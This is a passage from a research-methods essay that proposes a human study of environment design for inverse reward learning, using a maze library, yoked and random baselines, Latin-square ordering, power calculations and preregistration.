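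Locating where a simulated user goes wrong is difficult, but the design of *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized language models, helps. In one condition, GPT-4o reads a participant's real conversations with four models and ranks the models. In the other, it holds the conversations itself before ranking the models. A simulator that does well only in the first condition can judge people's past behavior but can't reproduce what they would do, and an environment designer needs it to do the latter.

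Current models may do better than GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025). But none of these studies had a language model steer a robot or walk through a maze in a person's place, and agreement on written feedback is weak evidence of how a model would do either. A model might plan a good route and never miss the gap, or it might miss a different one.

### Better simulators, or good enough?

Lindner and El-Assady think the field needs much better models of people that are personal, contextual and dynamic. A personal model would reflect someone's character and knowledge. For instance, a novice may be unable to demonstrate a task but able to judge it. A contextual model would account for the setting, since a doctor may assess an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. A dynamic model would change as people learn the task or lose motivation.

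Existing simulators cover parts of this list, but none accounts for much of the social setting. Laidlaw and Dragan's model adapts to one player's habits, and the demonstrator that starts with an empty table changes as it learns. Lindner and El-Assady offer research questions rather than an experiment, and they admit that realistic models will probably make learning harder. El-Assady also co-wrote the 2025 study with six types of feedback, which still left the amount of human noise to future research.

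Metcalf and colleagues are more accepting of simple simulators. They conclude from their comparison with about 2,000 people that scripted labels are justified for developing preference-learning methods and for ablations, in which researchers remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. They qualify this by saying that scripted labels are a good proxy for people under some circumstances.

Lindner and El-Assady also hope that researchers will be able to evaluate small changes to an algorithm without a user study, but they don't think today's simulators are good enough for that.

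Metcalf and colleagues have the better case for choices between clips. SDP and R4, two methods developed in simulation, kept their advantage when people gave the feedback, though each was compared with only one other method. The conclusion should not be extended to demonstrations, where the ranking of methods changed substantially between machine and human recordings. Environment design depends on demonstrations, often in places the person has never seen, so the case is weaker there.

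Simulators are most useful for finding faults. A matched simulator was enough to show that the learner kept requesting demonstrations from jail. A simulator can also show that a method fails when one answer in ten is wrong, which makes it too fragile to use with most people. Neither result requires a realistic simulator, and researchers can get both in an afternoon.

A success is harder to interpret, because the method has been tested only against the faults someone thought to program. For example, none of B-Pref's faulty teachers chooses clips to encourage the agent, although Ibarz and colleagues had reported that mistake in their annotators three years earlier.

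## What would a convincing study with people look like?

The main claim for environment design is that it identifies a person's reward with fewer demonstrations than random environments would need. A fairly small study could test this claim on people. Much of the design below follows established practice in human–robot interaction (HRI) research, with sources named. The parts without a named source, such as the maze library and the yoked comparison, are proposals.

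### Setting up the mazes

In *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, Hoffman and Zhao (2020) advise researchers to name a fair baseline in the hypothesis, since reviewers may reject a study whose method only beats a "strawman". Random choice can easily become a strawman. If many of the available mazes are useless, a method that merely avoids those will look good by comparison.

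The proposed study therefore uses a library of 200 mazes that have the same grid but different walls. As in Kleine Buening and colleagues' maze experiment, only the demonstrator knows where the goals and the lava are. The learner works from a fixed list of possible rewards, so it can compute an exact probability for each one. Every maze has at least one reachable goal, whichever reward on the list is the true one.

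The library also means participants won't have to wait long between demonstrations, because the learner has only 200 small mazes to evaluate each time, which should take seconds.

### Four ways to choose the next maze

Each participant gives ten demonstrations under each of four methods.

| Method | Next maze |
|---|---|
| Designed | The maze where the learner's current guess about this participant would do worst |
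| Yoked | The maze that the learner picked for an earlier participant at the same point |
| Random | A fresh random draw from the library |
| Fixed | The same maze every time |

The yoked method borrows from experimental psychology, where one subject receives the sequence of events that another subject's behaviour produced. Whatever route a participant takes, they get the mazes designed for another participant, in the same order. The learner interprets the demonstrations as usual but does not affect which maze comes next.

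Suppose the average regret is 1.0 with designed mazes, 1.4 with yoked mazes and 2.0 with random mazes. Design has then lowered regret by 1.0, of which 0.6 comes from using mazes that reveal more about people in general and 0.4 from adapting to the individual. If yoked mazes did as well as designed ones, developers could pick ten good mazes once and give them to everybody. That would be very useful for a slow method like ED-AIRL.

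The earlier participant should have had a different reward. Otherwise the yoked mazes would already suit the current participant's reward, and the comparison would measure only how well the learner adapts to a person's habits. The first few participants can receive sequences from the pilot. Since the learner starts with the same beliefs about everyone, its first designed maze will usually be the same for everyone. The game can mirror or rotate this maze the second time it appears so that participants don't recognize it.

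The researchers also run all four methods with the matched simulator to get the other half of the formula for the change in advantage. Running each method a thousand times in simulation takes very little computing, so nearly all the uncertainty in the result will come from the human data.

Two more simulations would help to explain any gap. The first would estimate the simulator's β from the participants' practice walks instead of using the learner's assumed value, which would show how much of the gap comes from people being noisier than expected. The second would run the simulator through the same designed mazes as each participant, with the same reward, so any remaining difference in what the learner infers must come from the demonstrations and not the choice of maze.

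### Should each person try every method?

When either design is feasible, Hoffman and Zhao generally prefer having each participant try every condition rather than just one. Each person then serves as their own control, and the study needs fewer people. But people change during a session as they get used to the task, learn from it and tire. Shaheen and colleagues randomized the order of their three feedback games and found that participants in the ice setting gave more cautious feedback in the first game than in the third (p = 0.009).

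Researchers usually control for order effects by varying the order of the conditions. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), every participant taught a robot with four algorithms, in an order taken from a Latin square, which is a set of orders in which each condition comes first, second, third and last equally often. The robot started from scratch each time.

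The Latin square below would suit the maze study. Each method also comes directly after each of the others exactly once.

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Designed | Random | Yoked | Fixed |
| B | Random | Fixed | Designed | Yoked |
| C | Fixed | Yoked | Random | Designed |
| D | Yoked | Designed | Fixed | Random |

The study randomly assigns equal numbers of people to each order. Hoffman and Zhao warn against just alternating between conditions, because this can introduce other differences, such as the time of day.

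Each participant also needs a different reward for each method, or they would practise the same reward all session. The pairing of rewards with methods should rotate across participants as well, so that no method is tested with the easiest reward more often than the others. Four orders and four rotations make 16 combinations, so the number of participants should be a multiple of 16.

Even when the order varies, someone who discovers a hidden gap in a designed maze may look for gaps in the random mazes that follow, which would make random choice seem better than it is. Half of the participants use the random method first, so the researchers can compare their scores on the random mazes with everyone else's. If the scores differ a lot, the fallback is a larger study in which each person uses only one method.

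### Whose reward counts as the true one?

The researchers can assign a reward by telling participants how many points each goal and each lava square is worth, then paying them for the points they collect. Ho and colleagues did this with their coloured grids, paying participants two cents a point. The advantage is that the researchers know the true reward, so they can compute regret.

Participants should earn money from their own walks, because ED-BIRL assumes that people pursue the reward for themselves. Paying them for the learner's success would encourage them to teach, which changes how people demonstrate.

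The learner also assumes a discount factor of 0.9, which no participant would guess. The game could show it by lowering every value on the board by 10% after each step, so a goal worth 100 points at the start would be worth 59 after five steps and 35 after ten. Leaving this out would be risky, because Skalse and Abate proved that a small difference between the assumed discount factor and the participant's can, in the worst case, badly distort the learned reward.

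Some designed mazes wall off the nearest goal, so they offer fewer points. To keep pay fair, the bonus can depend on the share of available points a person collects.

The main weakness of an assigned reward is that participants may not care much about it. Missing a gap worth 1 point costs a participant two cents, which someone in a hurry may sensibly ignore. A larger bonus would reduce this problem but not remove it. Assigned rewards are also easy to put into words, because researchers have to explain them to participants, whereas reward learning is mainly useful for goals that people find hard to write down.

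The alternative is to let people act on preferences they already have about things such as how closely a robot may carry a mug past their laptop. Researchers can't compute regret in that case, but they can test predictions. After the demonstrations, each participant chooses one route from each of 40 pairs, in environments that the learner hasn't used. The learner's score is the share of these choices that its inferred reward predicts.

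Even the correct reward can't predict every choice, because people are inconsistent. The researchers can estimate the highest possible accuracy by asking some questions twice. If a person repeats their answer 82% of the time, and each answer has the same independent chance of matching their real preference, that chance is 90%, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The correct reward would then predict only about 90% of their choices.

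A learner can also predict people's choices well while being wrong about what they want. If someone avoids edges because they wrongly believe the ground is slippery, they will avoid them again in the test, and a learner that concludes they dislike edges will predict their choices well. Drawing both routes on the screen prevents people from overlooking one, but it doesn't correct a false belief.

An assigned reward suits the main study better, because testing the claim requires knowing whether the learner has identified the reward. A second, smaller study could then test whether the result holds for people's own preferences.

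### From the instructions to the last walk

Hoffman and Zhao recommend writing the procedure like a stage script that covers every step from the participant's arrival to departure. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), participants watched an explanatory video and had a practice session, and the experimenter read from a script to keep the procedure the same for everyone. In the maze study, all the instructions can appear in the game, which leaves an experimenter little chance to hint at the hoped-for result. Participants shouldn't know which method is choosing their mazes.

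Shaheen and colleagues asked two comprehension questions and excluded anyone who failed them three times. The maze study's questions could cover what earns points, how quickly the points shrink and whether the walls can change between walks.

Practice is also common, but the amount varies. The 12 users in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) guided a simulated robot arm through ten practice movements before the main task. The 12 students in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) practised until they felt confident, and the researchers recorded how long that took.

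Too much practice could hide the errors the maze study is meant to detect. Someone who has walked 50 mazes with hidden gaps will have learned to look for gaps, much like a policy trained in every environment. Participants should therefore practise the controls on simple mazes outside the library until they reach a goal by the shortest route three times in a row. They should get no practice on the test mazes, because someone using environment design in a real application would also face unfamiliar mazes.

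Even with good instructions, participants' beliefs about the mazes will differ. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), a study of how people learn a robot's physics while operating it, notes that researchers have no direct access to a person's internal model. To get some evidence of what participants believe, the game shows one of the mazes again after each set of ten walks, marks a square and asks for the shortest route to it. A participant who still doesn't use the gap probably never noticed it, but one who does may have had a reason to avoid it earlier.

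If the study runs online, some participants may use AI tools. An AI agent that can operate a web browser could walk the mazes for them, and the demonstrations would again come from a program. To check for this, researchers can record the time of every key press and whether the player leaves the game window. They can also ask about AI use at the end, after promising that an honest answer won't affect payment.

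None of these checks should count as reliable until the researchers have tested them on this game. During the pilot, they could have several AI agents play it and see whether the recorded timings distinguish the agents from people playing in a supervised room. A strict timing rule might exclude people who are very good at games. Supervising everyone would be simpler, and would take 32 hours of laboratory time for 48 participants in 40-minute sessions.

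### Keeping the bad demonstrations

Hoffman and Zhao tell researchers to set their exclusion rules before recruiting anyone and to justify any exclusion they make later. In the maze study, researchers could reasonably exclude someone for failed comprehension questions, a technical fault or clear evidence of AI use, but they should never exclude someone for giving poor demonstrations.

*How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), a comparison of ways to guide a robot arm, shows two ways to handle bad demonstrations. Participants could repeat about 3% of demonstrations, and the researchers discarded the first attempts. Another 4% or so might have damaged the equipment when the robot replayed them, and the researchers counted these as failures.

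It is better for the maze study to include failed attempts. If someone gets lost or runs out of time, the learner should still receive the path they took. A learner in ordinary use can't discard mistakes it doesn't detect, and removing them from the data would make the participants look more like the simulator.

### What to measure

The main measure is regret in mazes outside the library. After each demonstration, the learner plans a route through each of 50 such mazes using its current reward estimate, and the researchers score the routes under the assigned reward. They rescale regret so that 0 is the best possible route and 1 is a random walk. Each person's score for a method is the average regret over all ten demonstrations, so it is low if the learner gets close to the right reward early.

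The claim is about needing fewer demonstrations, so the study should also report how many it takes to bring regret down to 0.1. Ten demonstrations won't be enough for some participants, so the researchers can't average this number across everyone. They can instead report the share of participants for whom the learner had reached 0.1 after one demonstration, after two, and so on.

Another measure is whether the learner's confidence is justified. Suppose that after the designed mazes, the learner gives the reward it ranks highest a probability of 99% for each of the 48 participants. If that confidence is justified, the learner should be wrong about 0.5 times on average. Five or more errors would then occur by chance in fewer than one study in 5,000, so they would be strong evidence of overconfidence. A study of this size couldn't distinguish a true accuracy of 99% from 97%, but it would detect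 an accuracy of only 71%, as in the invented gap maze.

The researchers can also compute how much the demonstrations helped the learner, as

log₂(probability of the true reward afterwards / probability of the true reward beforehand)

A score of 1 means the probability doubled. If the average over participants is negative, the learner would have done better to keep its initial beliefs.

The study should report failed demonstrations separately for each method, since designed mazes may cause more of them. It should also report the time from the appearance of the maze to the end of the walk. If designed mazes take 40 seconds each and random ones take 20, ten designed demonstrations take longer than 15 random ones. A graph of regret against minutes could therefore favor a different method from a graph of regret against demonstrations.

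Hoffman and Zhao recommend combining objective measures like these with participants' own reports. The NASA Task Load Index, a common workload questionnaire, asks about mental demand, effort and similar burdens. Kharyal and colleagues gave it to people who rated robot clips, and the average workload was only 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Planning a route is probably harder than rating a clip. Participants in the maze study should answer the questionnaire after each method, which would show whether designed mazes are more tiring.

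### How many people?

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) looked at 68 papers with human experiments from two human-robot interaction conferences in 2019 and 2020. They thought all 68 papers should have reported a power analysis, but only five did.

Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. They often express effect size as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and a d of 0.5 counts as medium. If each person uses only one method, detecting a medium effect takes 64 people per group, which means 128 people for designed and random mazes or 256 for all four methods.

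Far fewer people are needed if each of them uses both methods, because the test then looks at each person's difference between the two scores. The number is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d_z² + 2

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the 2 is a correction for small samples. As PAMLj's *Paired samples t-test*, a guide to power-analysis software, explains, d_z is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It equals d / √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between a person's two scores. With a d_z of 0.5, the study needs 34 people.

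A medium d gives a d_z of 0.5 only if the correlation is 0.5, however.

| Correlation between a person's two scores | d_z when d is 0.5 | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 65 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 34 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 21 |

In an example from Bartlett and colleagues, detecting an effect of 0.46 takes 152 people split into two groups, but only 40 if everyone does both conditions. The figure of 40 is correct if 0.46 is the d_z. If it is the ordinary d from studies with separate groups, as in their example, the figure also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, a correlation of 0.5 between people's scores in the two conditions.

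Nobody knows the correlation for maze demonstrations, so 34 people may be too few. The proposed sample is 48 people, which is a multiple of 16 and provides enough power even if the correlation is only 0.3.

Recent studies are often smaller. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) divided 26 participants between conditions to examine how people teach when a robot guides their choice of demonstrations. According to Hoffman and Zhao, even a study with 15 people per group has only a 26% chance of detecting a medium effect. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they find, because only an unusually large difference will reach significance.

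The choice of 0.5 also needs justification. Researchers often take the effect size from a pilot, but Bartlett and colleagues warn that estimates from small pilots vary widely. If ten people show a d_z of 0.5, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.2, which includes both no effect and a very large one. It is better to decide in advance on the smallest advantage that would make environment design worth the effort.

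The researchers can check the formula by simulating the whole study many times and counting how often it detects the effect. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) calculated a sample of 27 with a formula and 28 with a simulation, then rounded up to 32. Simulation is especially helpful for the maze study because it can include rotating rewards, failed walks and people who repeat their mistakes.

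### Analyzing the results

The main test should compare designed mazes with random ones. Four methods allow six pairwise comparisons, and testing them all would make a false positive much more likely. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of why HRI findings may not replicate, calculates that five tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. A secondary test can compare designed mazes with yoked ones, with a correction for the number of tests.

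Hoffman and Zhao recommend a multilevel model when each person contributes several scores. For this study, it could be

regret = method + position in the session + assigned reward + person + noise

The "person" term allows some people to be better demonstrators than others under every method. Without it, the analysis would treat one participant's four scores as if they came from four different people.

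A nonsignificant result wouldn't prove that design makes no difference. With 48 people, the 95% interval extends about 0.29 standard deviations of the difference scores on either side of the estimate. If the estimate is zero, the study rules out advantages larger than that but not smaller ones. The researchers should report the interval and compare it with the smallest advantage they had decided was worthwhile.

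### Why not collect more demonstrations from fewer people?

A convincing study should recruit many people instead of asking a few for many demonstrations each. A person who overlooks one gap is likely to overlook the next, so a second demonstration from the same person provides less new information than one from someone else. Ghosal and colleagues' 175 demonstrations came from seven participants, so they provide less information than 175 demonstrations from different people would.

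Suppose any two scores from the same person have a correlation of ρ, and N people give m demonstrations each. The average is then as precise as an average of

N·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent demonstrations, each from a different person. For seven people who give 25 each, with an assumed ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2. Their 175 demonstrations are worth about 21 independent ones.

| People | Demonstrations each | Total | Equivalent independent demonstrations |
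|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25 | 175 | 21 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 23 |
| 35 | 5 | 175 | 80 |
| 175 | 1 | 175 | 175 |

Seven people can never provide the equivalent of more than 7/0.3, or about 23, independent demonstrations, however many each person gives. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. At 0.1, the 175 demonstrations would be equivalent to 51 independent ones, and at 0.6, to 11.

This calculation applies to averages, such as the typical regret with designed mazes. When each person tries two methods, stable differences in skill cancel out, so less precision is lost. But people also differ in how much they benefit from designed mazes, and seven people provide only seven examples of that.

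### Reporting the study

A reader needs to know who took part. Fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies that Muslimani and Taylor surveyed had tested with people other than their authors, so a report should state that none of the participants worked on the method. *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?* (2022) reviewed papers from the main human-robot interaction conference from 2019 to 2021 and found that too few reported participants' gender, pay or method of recruitment.

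Muslimani and Taylor set a good example by reporting the gender, age range, ethnicity, education and technical background of all 16 participants in their user study. However, they mislabel the design as "between-subjects", although each participant taught both algorithms. A reader who took the label literally would choose the wrong statistical test.

Describing the participants lets readers see a sample's limits, though it doesn't make the sample representative. Shaheen and colleagues state that 97% of their participants were affiliated with a single university and the average age was 20. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, 11 of the 12 users were male. For the maze study, video game experience would also be worth recording, since it probably affects how often people overlook a route.

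Researchers should preregister the study, which means publishing the plan before they collect any data. Hoffman and Zhao say the plan usually includes the hypotheses, materials, procedure, sample size, exclusion rules and statistical tests. An adaptive study should also fix the learner's code, its β and the maze library in advance. Otherwise, researchers could adjust the learner after seeing how people behave and report only the version that worked.

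Preregistration allows unplanned analyses. Hoffman and Zhao encourage researchers to follow up unexpected patterns as long as they label these analyses as exploratory. Some researchers still resist preregistration, and according to *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023), they may fear unfair criticism for unplanned analyses.

The study needs approval from an ethics committee and informed consent from every participant. The consent form should cover publishing anonymized data. Shaheen and colleagues released their data and code, and Kharyal and colleagues released the ratings they collected.

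For the maze study, the shared data should include every path with its timing, its maze and the learner's beliefs at that moment. Other researchers could then test a different way of interpreting the same demonstrations, but they couldn't fully test a different way of choosing mazes, because it might pick mazes the participant never saw. The random walks may be the most reusable part of the data, since they cover the library without favoring any one method's choices.

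### A cheaper plan in four stages

The full study doesn't have to come first. Simulations can eliminate a weak method before anyone recruits a participant.

| Stage | Demonstrators | Question | When to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matched simulator | Do designed mazes beat random ones when every assumption holds? | The advantage is clear |
| 2 | Simulators that miss gaps, plan too few steps ahead or are still learning | How large do the errors have to be to cancel the advantage? | The advantage survives errors that people might plausibly make |
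| 3 | About 10 people | Do people understand the game, and how often do they overlook a route? | The game works, and people's error rates are within the range from stage 2 |
| 4 | 48 people | Do designed mazes still beat random ones? | |

The second stage addresses the concern about realism by giving researchers a threshold to compare with the pilot results. Suppose the simulations show that designed mazes lose their advantage once demonstrators miss more than 25% of hidden gaps. If the pilot participants miss about 10%, the full study is worth running. If they miss 60%, the researchers should first improve the learner's model of people or make the gaps easier to see.

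Ten people are enough for this rough comparison and for finding confusing instructions. Shaheen and colleagues ran two pilots, with 19 and 14 people, before their main experiment. Hoffman and Zhao insist that researchers keep pilot data out of the main results. They also rule out checking the results partway through to decide whether to add participants, because this greatly increases the risk of a false positive.

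Paying participants $10 each would cost only $580 for a pilot with ten people and a full study with 48, plus any bonuses. Most of the work would be building the game and supervising the sessions.

*Effect confirmed, patient dead*, Fischer's commentary on the primer, argues that the primer's narrow view of method neglects how context, culture and the interaction itself affect people's responses, and that it makes field studies next to impossible. The objection has less force against the maze study, which tests a specific causal claim that random assignment can settle. But it does limit how far the result would generalize, because a person guiding a robot around their own kitchen has habits, interruptions and reasons that a grid leaves out.

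Hoffman and Zhao suggest moving between online, laboratory and field studies. If designed mazes pass the laboratory test, researchers could next let a robot choose where a few people demonstrate a household task over several weeks, then interview them about the requests they found odd or ignored.
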